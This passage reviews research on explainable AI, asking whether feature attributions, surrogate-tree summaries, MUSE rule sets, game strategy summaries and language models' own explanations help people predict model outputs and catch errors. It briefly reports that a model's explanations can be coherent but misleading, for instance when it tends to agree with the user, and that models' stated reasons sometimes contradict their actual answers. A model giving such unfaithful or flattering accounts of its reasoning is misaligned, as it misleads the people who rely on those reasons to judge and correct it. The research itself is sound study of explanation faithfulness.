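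That comparison is hard to interpret because the six methods also produce maps that differ in appearance and complexity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by inventing both the AI and its explanations. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B, with a highlight on the part of the line that supposedly determined the class. For some participants the highlight covered exactly the right part, while for others only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped with the right part. The graphs represented nothing familiar, so participants could not use general knowledge. They practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

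People predicted less accurately when explanations had a 70 percent overlap with what the AI was using than when the overlap was complete, but reducing it further to 55 percent made no difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Accuracy fell with less sound explanations because fewer people worked out the rule, not because everyone did slightly worse. Even with perfectly sound explanations, many people failed to infer the rule, and only some did much better than chance. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI was using.

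Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so some recent work replaces the participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025), for example, gives a language model the explanations and scores how well it predicts another model's answers. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, checked whether 14 language models would rank types of explanation in the same order as people had in earlier studies. In a task about improving a medical classifier, 12 of them leaned towards the human order, but the agreement was clear for only five. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that a language model can make its predictions without using the explanation, in which case its score doesn't measure the explanation's quality. Experiments with people are still the better evidence, even though many of them used classifiers that are now old. A survey of the field, *A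 Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), notes that their results also vary considerably.

### What users have to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation can reveal errors only to someone who already knows something about the task. Their example is an alien who cannot read any human language and has to judge a program that sorts articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article the program has labelled "sports". The alien can learn that the program puts texts containing this string of symbols under "sports", and so get better at predicting its outputs. But the alien does not know whether basketball is a sport, so it cannot tell whether the label is right.

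The formal argument starts from how these explanations come about. Let h be the model, x an input and e an explanation of the output h(x). Methods such as LIME calculate e from h and x and from nothing else. Therefore

P(h(x) is wrong | x, h, e) = P(h(x) is wrong | x, h).

Someone who already had the input and the whole model would learn nothing about errors from an explanation. Real users don't know the whole model, so they can still learn about it from an explanation. Chen and colleagues prove that this may improve users' predictions of the output, but it adds no information about the right answer. They conclude that once users have seen the output, an explanation cannot help them judge whether it is wrong unless they bring knowledge of their own.

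This knowledge can take two forms. A user may know which information is relevant, and so distrust a prediction of reoffending that depends on race. Or they may know how a fact should affect the answer, and so distrust a model that treats more education as a sign of future crime. In the readmission example, the doctor knows that the patient goes to another hospital, and so has reason to doubt a prediction based on "few emergency visits".

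Chen and colleagues assume that a person who knows nothing about a task can do no better than follow the model. This overlooks the option of passing the case to someone else. Confidence scores can help with that choice, even though they, like explanations, come from the model alone. If the person knows that answers with 55 percent confidence are right 55 percent of the time, and a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, they should reject those answers. One of the user studies described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* is consistent with this objection, since explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve people's decisions beyond what they achieved with confidence scores.

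A user's beliefs about a task can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a classifier for fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. The word is a useful clue in those reviews because all the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would consider the word irrelevant and doubt the output, but a user who rejected every output based on it would reject many correct ones.

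To see how such beliefs affect people's use of explanations, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants were given the person's age and education, a prediction from a made-up model, and an explanation naming the feature that had mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who saw the real names.

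Among the participants with real names, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. When the model made a prediction such as a high income for a 24-year-old with a master's degree, these participants agreed 91 percent of the time if the explanation named education and 84 percent if it named age, although being 24 is a poor reason to expect a high income. When the prediction contradicted their beliefs, they agreed only 22 to 25 percent of the time. People evidently compared the prediction with their own opinion and paid much less attention to the explanation.

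The experiment had no data on true incomes, so it measured how often people agreed with the model, not whether they caught its errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly test their theorems. The leaf experiment is a better test of one theorem, because few participants could have named the plant families. Maps helped these participants predict the classifier's output, as the theory allows, but they still had no way to judge whether it had identified a leaf correctly.

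### Predicting errors in answers about images

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested separately whether people could predict the errors and the outputs of the system that answers questions about images. Participants could see, for example, what colour an umbrella was, so they had the knowledge that Chen and colleagues consider necessary.

Feedback helped with both tasks. Among people who saw no explanations, those who learned the result after each of the first 50 images then predicted errors with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for those who got no feedback. They predicted the system's exact answers with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 21 percent without feedback.

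Explanations made no significant difference on either task, whether the researchers showed them along with feedback, only during practice, or only during the test to people who had received no feedback. The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were maps that highlighted parts of the image or words of the question. The 280 participants were spread over many groups, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the benefit of feedback.

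The confidence bars may have failed because they contained little information about errors. A simple rule that predicted an error whenever the system's top confidence was low was only 60 percent accurate, hardly better than the 58 percent for always predicting success. Maps, however, can contain clues to errors. A small neural network given one type of map and the question predicted errors with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for a similar network given the image instead of the map. But the network needed many examples marked as right or wrong to find these clues. Without such examples, people would have had to work out for themselves what a bad map looks like.

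Knowing the right answer was not enough for these participants to benefit from explanations. They may also have needed to know more about how the system tends to behave. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper on the same system, a researcher who worked on programs of this kind predicted errors with 80 percent accuracy without any feedback. A researcher from another area of computer vision was 60 percent accurate. Both could see what was in the images, so the difference probably came from experience with such systems, although a comparison of two people is weak evidence.

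### Seeing the calculation and missing the mistake

In the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the explanation was completely sound and easy to apply. In total, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments, most of them with the help of a model. One version of the model used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

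Some participants saw this calculation for each apartment, and others saw only the resulting price. Other groups used a version with eight features, again with or without the calculation. With a model this simple, an explanation of one price also shows how the model calculates all the others.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature calculation predicted the price the model would give much more accurately than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their own estimates.

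To test whether people could correct the model's errors, the researchers used apartments with too many bathrooms. One real apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. People who had no model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. In the model's formula, $700,000 of this comes from the second and third bathrooms, which hardly anyone would pay for in a one-bedroom apartment.

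In three of the four experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected the price less than people who could not, even though they should have found this easier to notice. The table shows the difference for the three-bathroom apartment, worked out from the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report.

| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the price if they saw the calculation |
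|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.3 |
| 3: own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | no difference |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.4 |
| 4: warning about the unusual apartment | 403 | no difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants read in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than participants without the message, and it no longer mattered whether they could see the calculation. In the third experiment, participants had estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, which may also have made them look at the rooms.

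Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's price before giving their own. Those who knew the formula could work out that the model's price would be very high, and may have started from that figure. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out this step, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot fully explain it.

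The effects are modest, and they come from ordinary people using one model for one task. Corrections are also an imperfect measure of whether people notice errors, because someone may suspect that a price is wrong and still be unsure how far to adjust it. Even so, these participants had a sound explanation, could predict the output and knew enough about apartments to find three bathrooms strange, but they did not notice that the rule was misleading in this case. Chen and colleagues argue that people need knowledge of the task to catch errors, and this experiment shows that people who have that knowledge may not use it unless something prompts them.

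### Explanations that include errors

Developers could add information about right answers to explanations calculated from the model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model has been right when it relied on a given feature, for example that it is 90 percent accurate when "Chicago" is important. In the readmission case, the doctor might read that the classifier is right for only 70 percent of patients whose low score is mainly due to few emergency visits. At the stakes described earlier, the doctor should accept a score only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, and so should set these scores aside. The doctor could do this without inferring a rule or knowing where each patient goes for emergency care. The developer would need enough past cases with known outcomes to calculate the figure, and would have to update it whenever the model changed.

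In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, StarCraft players understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses better after seeing explanations of its actions. They already had moderate skill at the game, which fits the argument that users need knowledge of the task for explanations to help. But besides the reasons for each action, the players saw a graph of the AI's forecast of its own performance. The study did not test the graph and the reasons separately, so the players may have learned about the AI's failures mainly from the forecast.

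## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict its behaviour?

A classifier needs a separate method, such as LIME, to explain its outputs, but a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. Anyone can read this explanation, and a user who doubts a step can ask about it. But the model produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe how the model reached the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes genuine introspection as unlikely and warns that a model can give coherent but misleading reasons, for example because it tends to agree with the user. Since nobody has a true record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation, many researchers ask the more practical question of whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will answer next.

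### Bacon in Casablanca

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives an example of counterfactual simulation, in which a person uses a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to an altered question. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon, which is pork, and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. Someone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite. The explanation was logical and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

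The paper was the first to use this test on explanations in free text, and it introduced two measures:

precision = (inferred answers that match the model's) / (altered questions whose answers a reader can infer)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two such questions)

An explanation is more general if it covers a wider range of questions. For example, one based on the claim that humans do not eat meat would be more general than one based on the claim that Muslims do not eat pork, which covers questions about pork dishes. Language models wrote ten altered questions for each explanation, and readers could infer an answer to about six of them. Precision is the share of these inferred answers that match the model's answers, so five matches out of six would give 83 percent.

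On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 82 percent for GPT-4. The two models answered 76 percent of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and always predicted the right answer might have done nearly as well. The researchers did not test anyone without explanations. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision averaged 89 percent although the models were right only 67 percent of the time, which suggests that those explanations did reveal something about the models' preferences. But the reader in that task was GPT-4, which was also one of the models being explained.

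The researchers also asked people to rate how factually correct and logical each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), even though the raters agreed moderately with each other (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a long answer, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into separate points and counts how many appear in the model's next output. If the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect the model's summary of an article about the opening of the 2024 Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

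GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries included 81 or 89 percent of the expected points, depending on whether it wrote the explanation before or after the summary. For replies to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website, the figures were 51 and 59 percent. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that small changes matter more in medicine. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a supplement if they mention taking one with a lot of caffeine.

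Measurement error may explain part of the gap between the two tasks, because the language model that split the explanations into points did so correctly for 96 percent of the news explanations but only 57 percent of the medical ones. The news task's high score is also hard to interpret, because almost any summary of a news story mentions the main event, and Limpijankit and colleagues did not check how many of the points a reader would have expected without an explanation.

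### What people gained

Hong and Roth reported the missing comparison in January 2026. They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth altered them in seven ways because they suspected that the benefit of an explanation depends on the kind of question that follows it. The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly.

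| How the question was altered | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Different term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Added fact | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Reversed assumption | Could Oscars replace bowling pins if they had the same size, shape and weight? | 36% | 40% |
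| New question by Llama 3.3 | No fixed pattern | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | No fixed pattern | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | No fixed pattern | 46% | 47% |

Each figure is based on 100 predictions, so about 15 more predictions out of 700 were correct after the explanations. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and Hong and Roth report no statistical test of it.

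The two-point gain could also come from the order of the study. Everyone first predicted the answers without explanations, then saw the same questions again with explanations. A second look might by itself improve some predictions and explain part of the large rise in confidence. Hong and Roth do not mention a group that saw the explanations first, or one that made both rounds of predictions without any. The order could also have hidden a benefit, if people were tired by the second round or reluctant to change their first answers. The study therefore can't show whether the explanations caused the gain.

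Participants' written reasons help show when explanations are useful. Some participants found a fact in the explanation that settled the follow-up question. One read about programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would not answer that most pupils were guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, people had to guess. Convincing details could also mislead them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous.

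### Why the model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also had two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, predict answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. Step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering was no more useful than an explanation it wrote afterwards.

Much of the difference between the judges and the people comes from the scoring. People had to choose yes or no, whereas the judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong prediction. In one typical condition, without explanations, the weaker judge attempted 44 of every 100 questions and got 36 right. With explanations, it attempted 77 and got 66 right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81 to 85 percent.

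A fairer comparison would treat each case where the judge declined as a coin toss. The judge would then get about 64 right without explanations and 77 with them, a gain of 14 points instead of 30. The same correction reduces the average gains to roughly 15 points for the weaker judge and 8 for the stronger one. These gains are still larger than the human gain, but a judge forced to choose might have done better than a coin toss.

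The judges were poor substitutes for the participants. The weaker one made the same prediction as a person about 60 percent of the time and the stronger one about 57 percent, when coin tosses would agree half the time. According to Kenny and colleagues, even a heavily biased judge can rank two kinds of explanation correctly if its bias differs between them by less than the true difference for people. But if the true difference is two points, a judge whose bias differs by three could rank the better explanation second.

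A judge may also be answering the questions itself instead of predicting the model's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) tested this with text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's experiments, the classifier was right on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the right label would score 50 percent. Yet on several datasets, simulators given only a description of the task, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored over 70 percent. They must therefore have made at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors too. Adding explanations left most predictions unchanged, and explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

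The researchers then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop the simulators from solving the task directly. But an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for then scored higher than all the real explanations they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

The study did not test language models explaining their own answers, so it does not show that Hong and Roth's judges ignored the explanations, and those judges' accuracy did change a good deal. The study does suggest another reason for that change, which is that an explanation of a general knowledge question contains facts that help a judge answer the next question. A weaker judge should then benefit more because it knows fewer facts, and the weaker judge in Hong and Roth did benefit more.

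### Reasoning compared with evidence

Hong and Roth's second study, from June 2026, used questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions could not be answered from the text. A language model answered one question and explained its answer, and GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The researchers compared the model's own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most affect the answer by altering the passage and recording how the answer changes. The table shows the average gain in exactly predicted answers for three small models.

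| What GPT-5 mini saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten more fluently | 2.1 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped prediction far more than an explanation written afterwards, which contradicts the January result. A likely reason is that when two questions share a passage, reasoning about one can give away the answer to the other. In one example, the model's reasoning included the fact that the text did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asked when that office was founded. This also fits the earlier finding that one model's reasoning helped almost as much in predicting other models' answers.

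The fluent version did poorly because the rewrite made the evidence easier to read but added no information. Users may well prefer it, as they might prefer a polished explanation from a chatbot. Hong and Roth did not repeat this comparison with people, so it is unclear whether the explanations that helped GPT-5 mini would also help people.

### Newer models and more natural questions

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs were real records, for example of heart patients or bank customers, that differed in one or two details. Using real records avoids the strange questions that can result when a language model invents the changes. Each model judged the first case in a pair and explained its answer.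 Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

To compare models that are easier or harder to predict, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy on GPT-5.2's behaviour from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, removing about 35 percent of their errors. Across models, the reduction in errors ranged from 11 percent for the smallest model to 37 percent for the best. Larger models did better within some families, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size.

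The benefit of explanations varied widely by topic. They removed 43 percent of the errors in predicting the models' diabetes diagnoses, but only 6 percent in moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, contrary to its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. For some small models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse.

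Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong in 6 to 15 percent of cases after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the predictors might have got some of these cases wrong without the explanation.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of explanations should allow for this instead of relying on a single answer. Mayne and colleagues asked one model each question many times and estimated that even always predicting its most common answer would have removed only 78 percent of the predictors' errors. The explanations might have included a warning that the answer could vary, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

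These predictors were also language models. The two most accurate gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12. Comparing predictions made with and without explanations gives much stronger evidence than a precision score alone, but it doesn't show how much a person would gain.

### How an unsound explanation can help

Suppose a model answers that people outlive monkeys, and its explanation is that people live for about 80 years and monkeys for about 20. But the model only repeated a fact from its training data and never compared the two numbers, so the explanation is unsound. Even so, a reader who believes it will compare lifespans to predict the model's answers about other animals, and will be right wherever the model has learned the correct fact.

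An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour by describing the task well, even if it describes the model badly. To measure how much of the benefit might come from this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The substitute explanations could not be based on what had happened inside the original model, yet they provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit.

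Mayne and colleagues attribute the small remainder to self-knowledge, or information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. They may be right, but a model could have such information without observing its own reasoning. For example, a model that usually gives cholesterol a lot of weight may also tend to mention cholesterol in its explanations, whether or not it gave cholesterol much weight in that particular case.

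Explanations can also correct a tendency of the person or model making the prediction to expect too many answers to change. In Mayne and colleagues' study, when the answer to the second case was the same as the first, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time. With explanations, they did so 12 to 20 percent of the time. An explanation that lists the decisive facts makes it easier to see that the altered detail is not one of them, even if the model did not use those facts in the way it describes.

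Mayne and colleagues define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps predict related answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* uses "faithful" for an explanation that reflects the true causes of an answer. An unsound explanation that happens to give good predictions is useful to someone who only wants to know what the model will answer next, but not to someone who wants to know whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis.

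### The next answer and the next error

In the lifespan example, the reader's predictions fail exactly where the model has learned a wrong fact. Their method gives the correct answer about turtles and sharks, so it doesn't predict the model's mistake, and nothing in the first explanation indicated that the model would get this wrong.

Explanations can make a user better at predicting a model without helping the user foresee any of its errors. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user always predicts that it will give the answer the user thinks is right. If the user is right about 70 percent of the questions, and user and model make their mistakes independently, the user's predictions are correct in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent, of cases. If explanations then teach the user enough about the subject to get 90 percent right, the predictions are correct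 in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, of cases.

None of these studies asked people whether the model's next answer would be wrong. Hong and Roth's January study comes closest, because it looked separately at cases where the model got the first question wrong. In those cases, explanations made the judges less likely to expect the same answer to the follow-up. For GPT-4, the drop was 20 to 30 percentage points on questions written by language models, and usually under 10 on the others. Expecting a different answer is reasonable after seeing a mistake, but judges can do so without knowing whether the next answer will be right.

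To measure whether a model's explanations help people predict its behaviour, future studies could score predictions separately for the model's right and wrong answers and include extra errors in the test, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends.

A model's explanation can sometimes help a reader predict its errors. Suppose a model correctly says that eagles can fly, but explains that all birds can. A reader who knows that penguins can't fly can predict that the model will get them wrong. This works only if the mistake appears in the explanation, the reader recognizes it, and the model applies the same reasoning to the next question. In the Casablanca example, a careful reader would have found no mistake in GPT-4's explanation and would still have mispredicted its answer about pork belly.

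## Do summaries of a whole model work better than explanations of single cases?

A user who has read an explanation of one answer still has to work out what the system would do with other inputs. A global summary describes the outputs for all inputs. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) gives both kinds of explanation for small models that predict heart disease. In its example, Mr Bender is at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount a day, even though he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. A reader of this local explanation can't tell whether heavy smoking alone would lead to the same prediction. The global summary lists all four sets of conditions for high risk, including heavy smoking alone.

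But the summary takes longer to read, and Mr Bender's model is tiny. A summary of a larger model has to leave things out to stay readable.

### How to make a summary

A developer can summarize a model by training a much simpler model to reproduce its outputs on many inputs. Researchers call a decision tree trained this way a surrogate tree. The simpler model can also be a decision list, whose rules apply in order, so the fifth rule covers only cases that fit none of the first four. The rules in a decision set have no order. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) notes that a reader can scan a decision set for the rule that applies.

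*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE, a method that builds two-level decision sets. The outer level divides people into groups, such as smokers who do not exercise, and the inner level gives the rules for each group. Users can choose the features that define the groups. MUSE starts from many possible conditions and searches for a small set of rules that matches the model's outputs, covers nearly every case and rarely applies two rules to the same case.

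The usual measure of a summary's soundness is its fidelity:

fidelity = (inputs for which summary and model give the same output) / (all inputs).

For a neural network that diagnosed depression, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80 percent with an average of ten conditions per rule. The other methods that Lakkaraju and colleagues tried needed at least 20 to match it. Ten conditions are already a lot to remember, and higher fidelity takes more effort from the reader.

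MUSE also uses only conditions that hold for at least 1 percent of the data. The depression records covered about 33,000 people, so if fewer than about 330 of them had a symptom, it could not appear in the summary, even if the network always failed on those people.

### What a faithful summary can miss

Suppose a developer summarizes a readmission classifier with a small surrogate tree. The tree predicts readmission for patients with two or more recent emergency visits, and for patients with fewer visits but a low lymphocyte percentage. It rates everyone else low risk. The classifier also uses age, which the tree leaves out. Among 100 patients, the classifier predicts readmission for ten young patients whom the tree rates low risk. The two agree on the other 90, so the tree's fidelity is 90 percent.

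Two hospitals use this classifier, and each has 100 patients with the same records. The classifier is right for 90 patients at each hospital, but the 10 it gets wrong are different.

| Branch of the tree | Patients | Same output from tree and classifier | Classifier right, hospital A | Classifier right, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more visits | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fewer visits, low lymphocytes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
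| Fewer visits, normal lymphocytes | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

At hospital A, the classifier makes its ten errors on the ten young patients, and all ten are among the 10 percent of outputs missing from the summary. A doctor who had memorized the tree would expect a low-risk output for these patients and would not know that age mattered.

At hospital B, the tree reproduces all ten wrong outputs but doesn't show that they are wrong. Higher fidelity would not help. The hospitals differ only in which patients came back, and the developer makes the summary from the patients' records and the classifier's outputs, so even a perfect summary would be identical at both.

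Finding the errors requires comparing the outputs with what happened to the patients, as in the last two columns. At the earlier stakes of 4 points gained or 16 lost, a doctor who accepts everything earns 200 points at either hospital. At hospital B, a doctor who knows that the classifier is right for only half of the middle branch can reject those outputs and earn 320. At hospital A, the classifier is right for 80 percent of the last branch, which is the break-even point, so knowing each branch's accuracy doesn't raise the score. A doctor there who knew about the young patients could earn 360. Adding accuracy figures to a summary therefore helps only if its branches separate the errors from the correct outputs well enough.

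A high-fidelity summary can also hide the reasons for a model's outputs. If a model relies on race, and race closely follows postcode in the data, a summary that mentions only postcodes could match nearly all of the model's outputs. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a user study in which misleading explanations of this general kind led domain experts to trust a problematic model.

### Can people read the rules?

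Lakkaraju and colleagues tested three kinds of summary of the depression network on 33 people. Each person saw one summary and answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman would certainly count as healthy, and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with MUSE summaries customized for each question. If a question was about smoking and exercise, for instance, those features defined the groups.

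| Summary | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| MUSE, customized | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The differences in accuracy are small. If each group had 11 people, the percentages correspond to about 46, 49, 52 and 54 correct answers out of 55, and Lakkaraju and colleagues report no statistical tests. The differences in time are larger, but even with the customized summary, participants took more than a minute per question, which is a long time for a busy doctor. The researchers also chose the features for the customized summaries, while a doctor looking for unknown failures would have to guess which features to ask about.

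These scores measure how well people read the summary, because an answer counted as correct if it followed from the summary's rules, even if the network would have given a different output. If a summary matches the network 80 percent of the time and someone applies it correctly 94.5 percent of the time, they would predict the network's output in about 77 percent of cases (0.945 × 0.8 + 0.055 × 0.2).

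Lakkaraju and colleagues had also planned to compare MUSE with LIME, which explains single predictions. In early discussions, they found that people could hardly answer the study's questions with LIME, because it does not specify which other patients an explanation applies to. The researchers instead asked 12 people which they would rather use, and all 12 chose MUSE. But the study's questions were about groups of patients, which MUSE describes.

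People who rated explanations of individual cases were much less impressed with MUSE. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), 20 researchers and postgraduates gave it an average of 2.24 out of 5 for data in tables and 1.24 for text. On text, it came last, behind LIME and the paper's own method. One likely reason is that text can contain thousands of different words, so a short list of rules may include none of the words in a given message.

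### Global and local explanations compared

Sivaprasad and colleagues showed 50 people predictions for five patients, with local explanations for some and global ones for others. Most participants preferred the global explanations, but a smaller group preferred the local ones. Each global explanation also identified the rule that applied to the patient, so people who chose it got the local explanation as well.

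Participants marked the features they thought the model used, and the researchers counted the mistakes. People made more mistakes when the explanations were more complex, but did not rate the complex explanations as significantly harder to understand. The mistakes are hard to compare between local and global explanations, because the correct answer for a local explanation was the handful of features behind one prediction, while for a global explanation it was every feature in the tree.

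The models in this study were decision trees, so the explanations did not have to approximate them. But the trees were wrong for about 15 to 23 percent of patients, and the study did not test whether participants could identify those patients.

*Incremental XAI* (2024) offers a better comparison because it tested whether people could predict an AI's price estimates both with the explanation in view and after it was gone. The explanations listed how much each feature added to the price. Some participants saw one global set of weights for every case, others saw local weights that changed from case to case, and others saw "subglobal" weights, with a separate set for each of a few groups of cases. The rest saw incremental explanations, which start with general weights and add a few adjustments for special cases.

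The global explanation was quick to use but not faithful enough to the model to be the most helpful. Local explanations improved people's predictions only while on the screen, because people could not work out the weights for new cases without them. On special cases, people who had learned from subglobal or incremental explanations made errors 17.7 percent smaller than people who had learned from local ones. The subglobal explanations were slow to use, but the incremental ones were as fast as the global explanation.

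Both sides are partly right, because people have trouble assembling a general rule from single explanations, and one simple rule for everything is often wrong. Explaining a few groups of cases partly avoids both problems, and developers don't have to define the groups by hand. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues build a tree that has explanations of single cases at the bottom and combines them into explanations of larger groups at each higher level. A user could start with a broad group and look more closely where it matters, but errors concentrated in a small group would still be easy to miss near the top of the tree.

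### Scenes from a game

Rules are a poor way to summarize an AI that plays a video game, because its input is a stream of images. Researchers can instead show people a few well-chosen scenes of its play, called a strategy summary. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, did this for AIs that play Pacman. Their method looks for moments when the choice of move matters most. In each situation s, the AI has an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from each action a, and the importance of the situation is

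I(s) = (highest Q) − (second-highest Q).

If an AI next to a ghost values turning left at 90 and its next-best move at 20, the step's importance is the difference, 70. In an empty corridor, where the best two moves are worth 60 and 58, the importance is 2. The method ranks 10,000 recorded steps by importance and takes the top five, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen. Each scene shows the important step and ten steps on each side of it. At the videos' playback speed, the summary lasts about 14 seconds and represents 22 minutes of play.

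Huber and colleagues trained three AIs to play the same game. One was rewarded with the ordinary game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They showed 133 people either important or random scenes of the AIs playing. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, a kind of attribution map, to explain individual moves. Participants picked the better player from each pair of AIs and named the objects that mattered most to each AI's strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost them for wrong ones.

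| Scenes | Saliency maps | Better AI chosen | Average points for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

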